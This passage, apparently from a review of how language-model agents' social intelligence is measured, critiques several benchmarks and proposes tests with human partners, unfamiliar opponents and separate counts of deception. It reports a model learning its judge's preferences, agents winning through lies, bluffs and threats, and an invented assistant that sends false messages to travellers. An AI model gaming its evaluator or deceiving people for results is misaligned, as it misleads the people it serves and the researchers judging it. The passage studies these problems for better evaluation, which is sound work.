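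This agrees with Shoresh and colleagues about the importance of influence, but neither study tested it independently. Smith and colleagues inferred persuasive ability from scores in settings that the organisers thought required it, but those settings may also have required other skills. The low average also doesn't establish a limit on what language models can do. The contest used one small model, and several teams reported much higher scores on the practice situations, so their agents may have been overfitted to them.

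### What a sound measure would need

Most of this evidence comes from language models interacting with each other. Shoresh and colleagues used no human players, and *SOTOPIA* included only 60 conversations with people. The randomised persuasion trials described earlier show that agents can be tested on thousands of people. A measure of social intelligence should include at least some tests with human partners, so that researchers can check whether these produce the same ranking as the tests with models.

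A test should also use partners the agent has never met. An agent that practises against the same opponents can learn their habits, as *SOTOPIA-π*'s model learned the preferences of its judge. *Agent Island* (2026) draws seven models at random for a game of private talks, speeches and votes, so a new model faces a changing mix of rivals. But if opponents keep getting stronger, an agent's rating can stay flat while it improves. Keeping a few opponents fixed would make that progress visible. Weak opponents can also distort ratings. In *MINDGAMES* (2026), a contest with 944 agents, rankings in a hidden-role game partly reflected which agents survived their opponents' invalid moves.

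Meeting the same partner repeatedly is a separate test. In *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), models with a simple memory became worse at achieving their goals over a series of encounters, while people continued to do well.

The effects on the people being influenced also matter. A delta in *PERSO* shows that a reply changed someone's mind, but not that the new opinion is better supported. Where the payoffs are known, as in many games, researchers can check whether the influenced party ended up better off than they would have been without the agent. *Agent Island* lets eliminated players choose the winner, but they might unknowingly choose someone who deceived them.

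Evaluations need to count deception and threats separately from overall scores. In Survivor, a threat such as "attack me and I'll attack you" could earn a high score for influence, and in *SocialGym*'s bluffing games, a successful lie raises a player's rating. Both may be acceptable in a game where everyone knows the rules, but a high rating could reflect skills nobody wants in a mediator.

A single score can hide information, as in this invented example of two travel assistants that each work on 100 evenings. As before, each traveller values the taxi at 3, the bus at 2 and being stranded at 0.

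| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings when the travellers shared the taxi | 70 | 70 |
| Evenings when they all took the bus | 25 | 5 |
| Evenings when they missed both | 5 | 25 |
| Average value to each traveller | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Evenings with a false message | 0 | 60 |
| Evenings with a threat | 0 | 0 |

Both assistants would get the same score for filling taxis. A would score higher on average value to travellers, but B would still score above sending everyone home by bus, which is worth 2. Only the count of false messages shows how B got its results, and combining that count with the other measures would require someone to decide how many filled taxis offset one false message.
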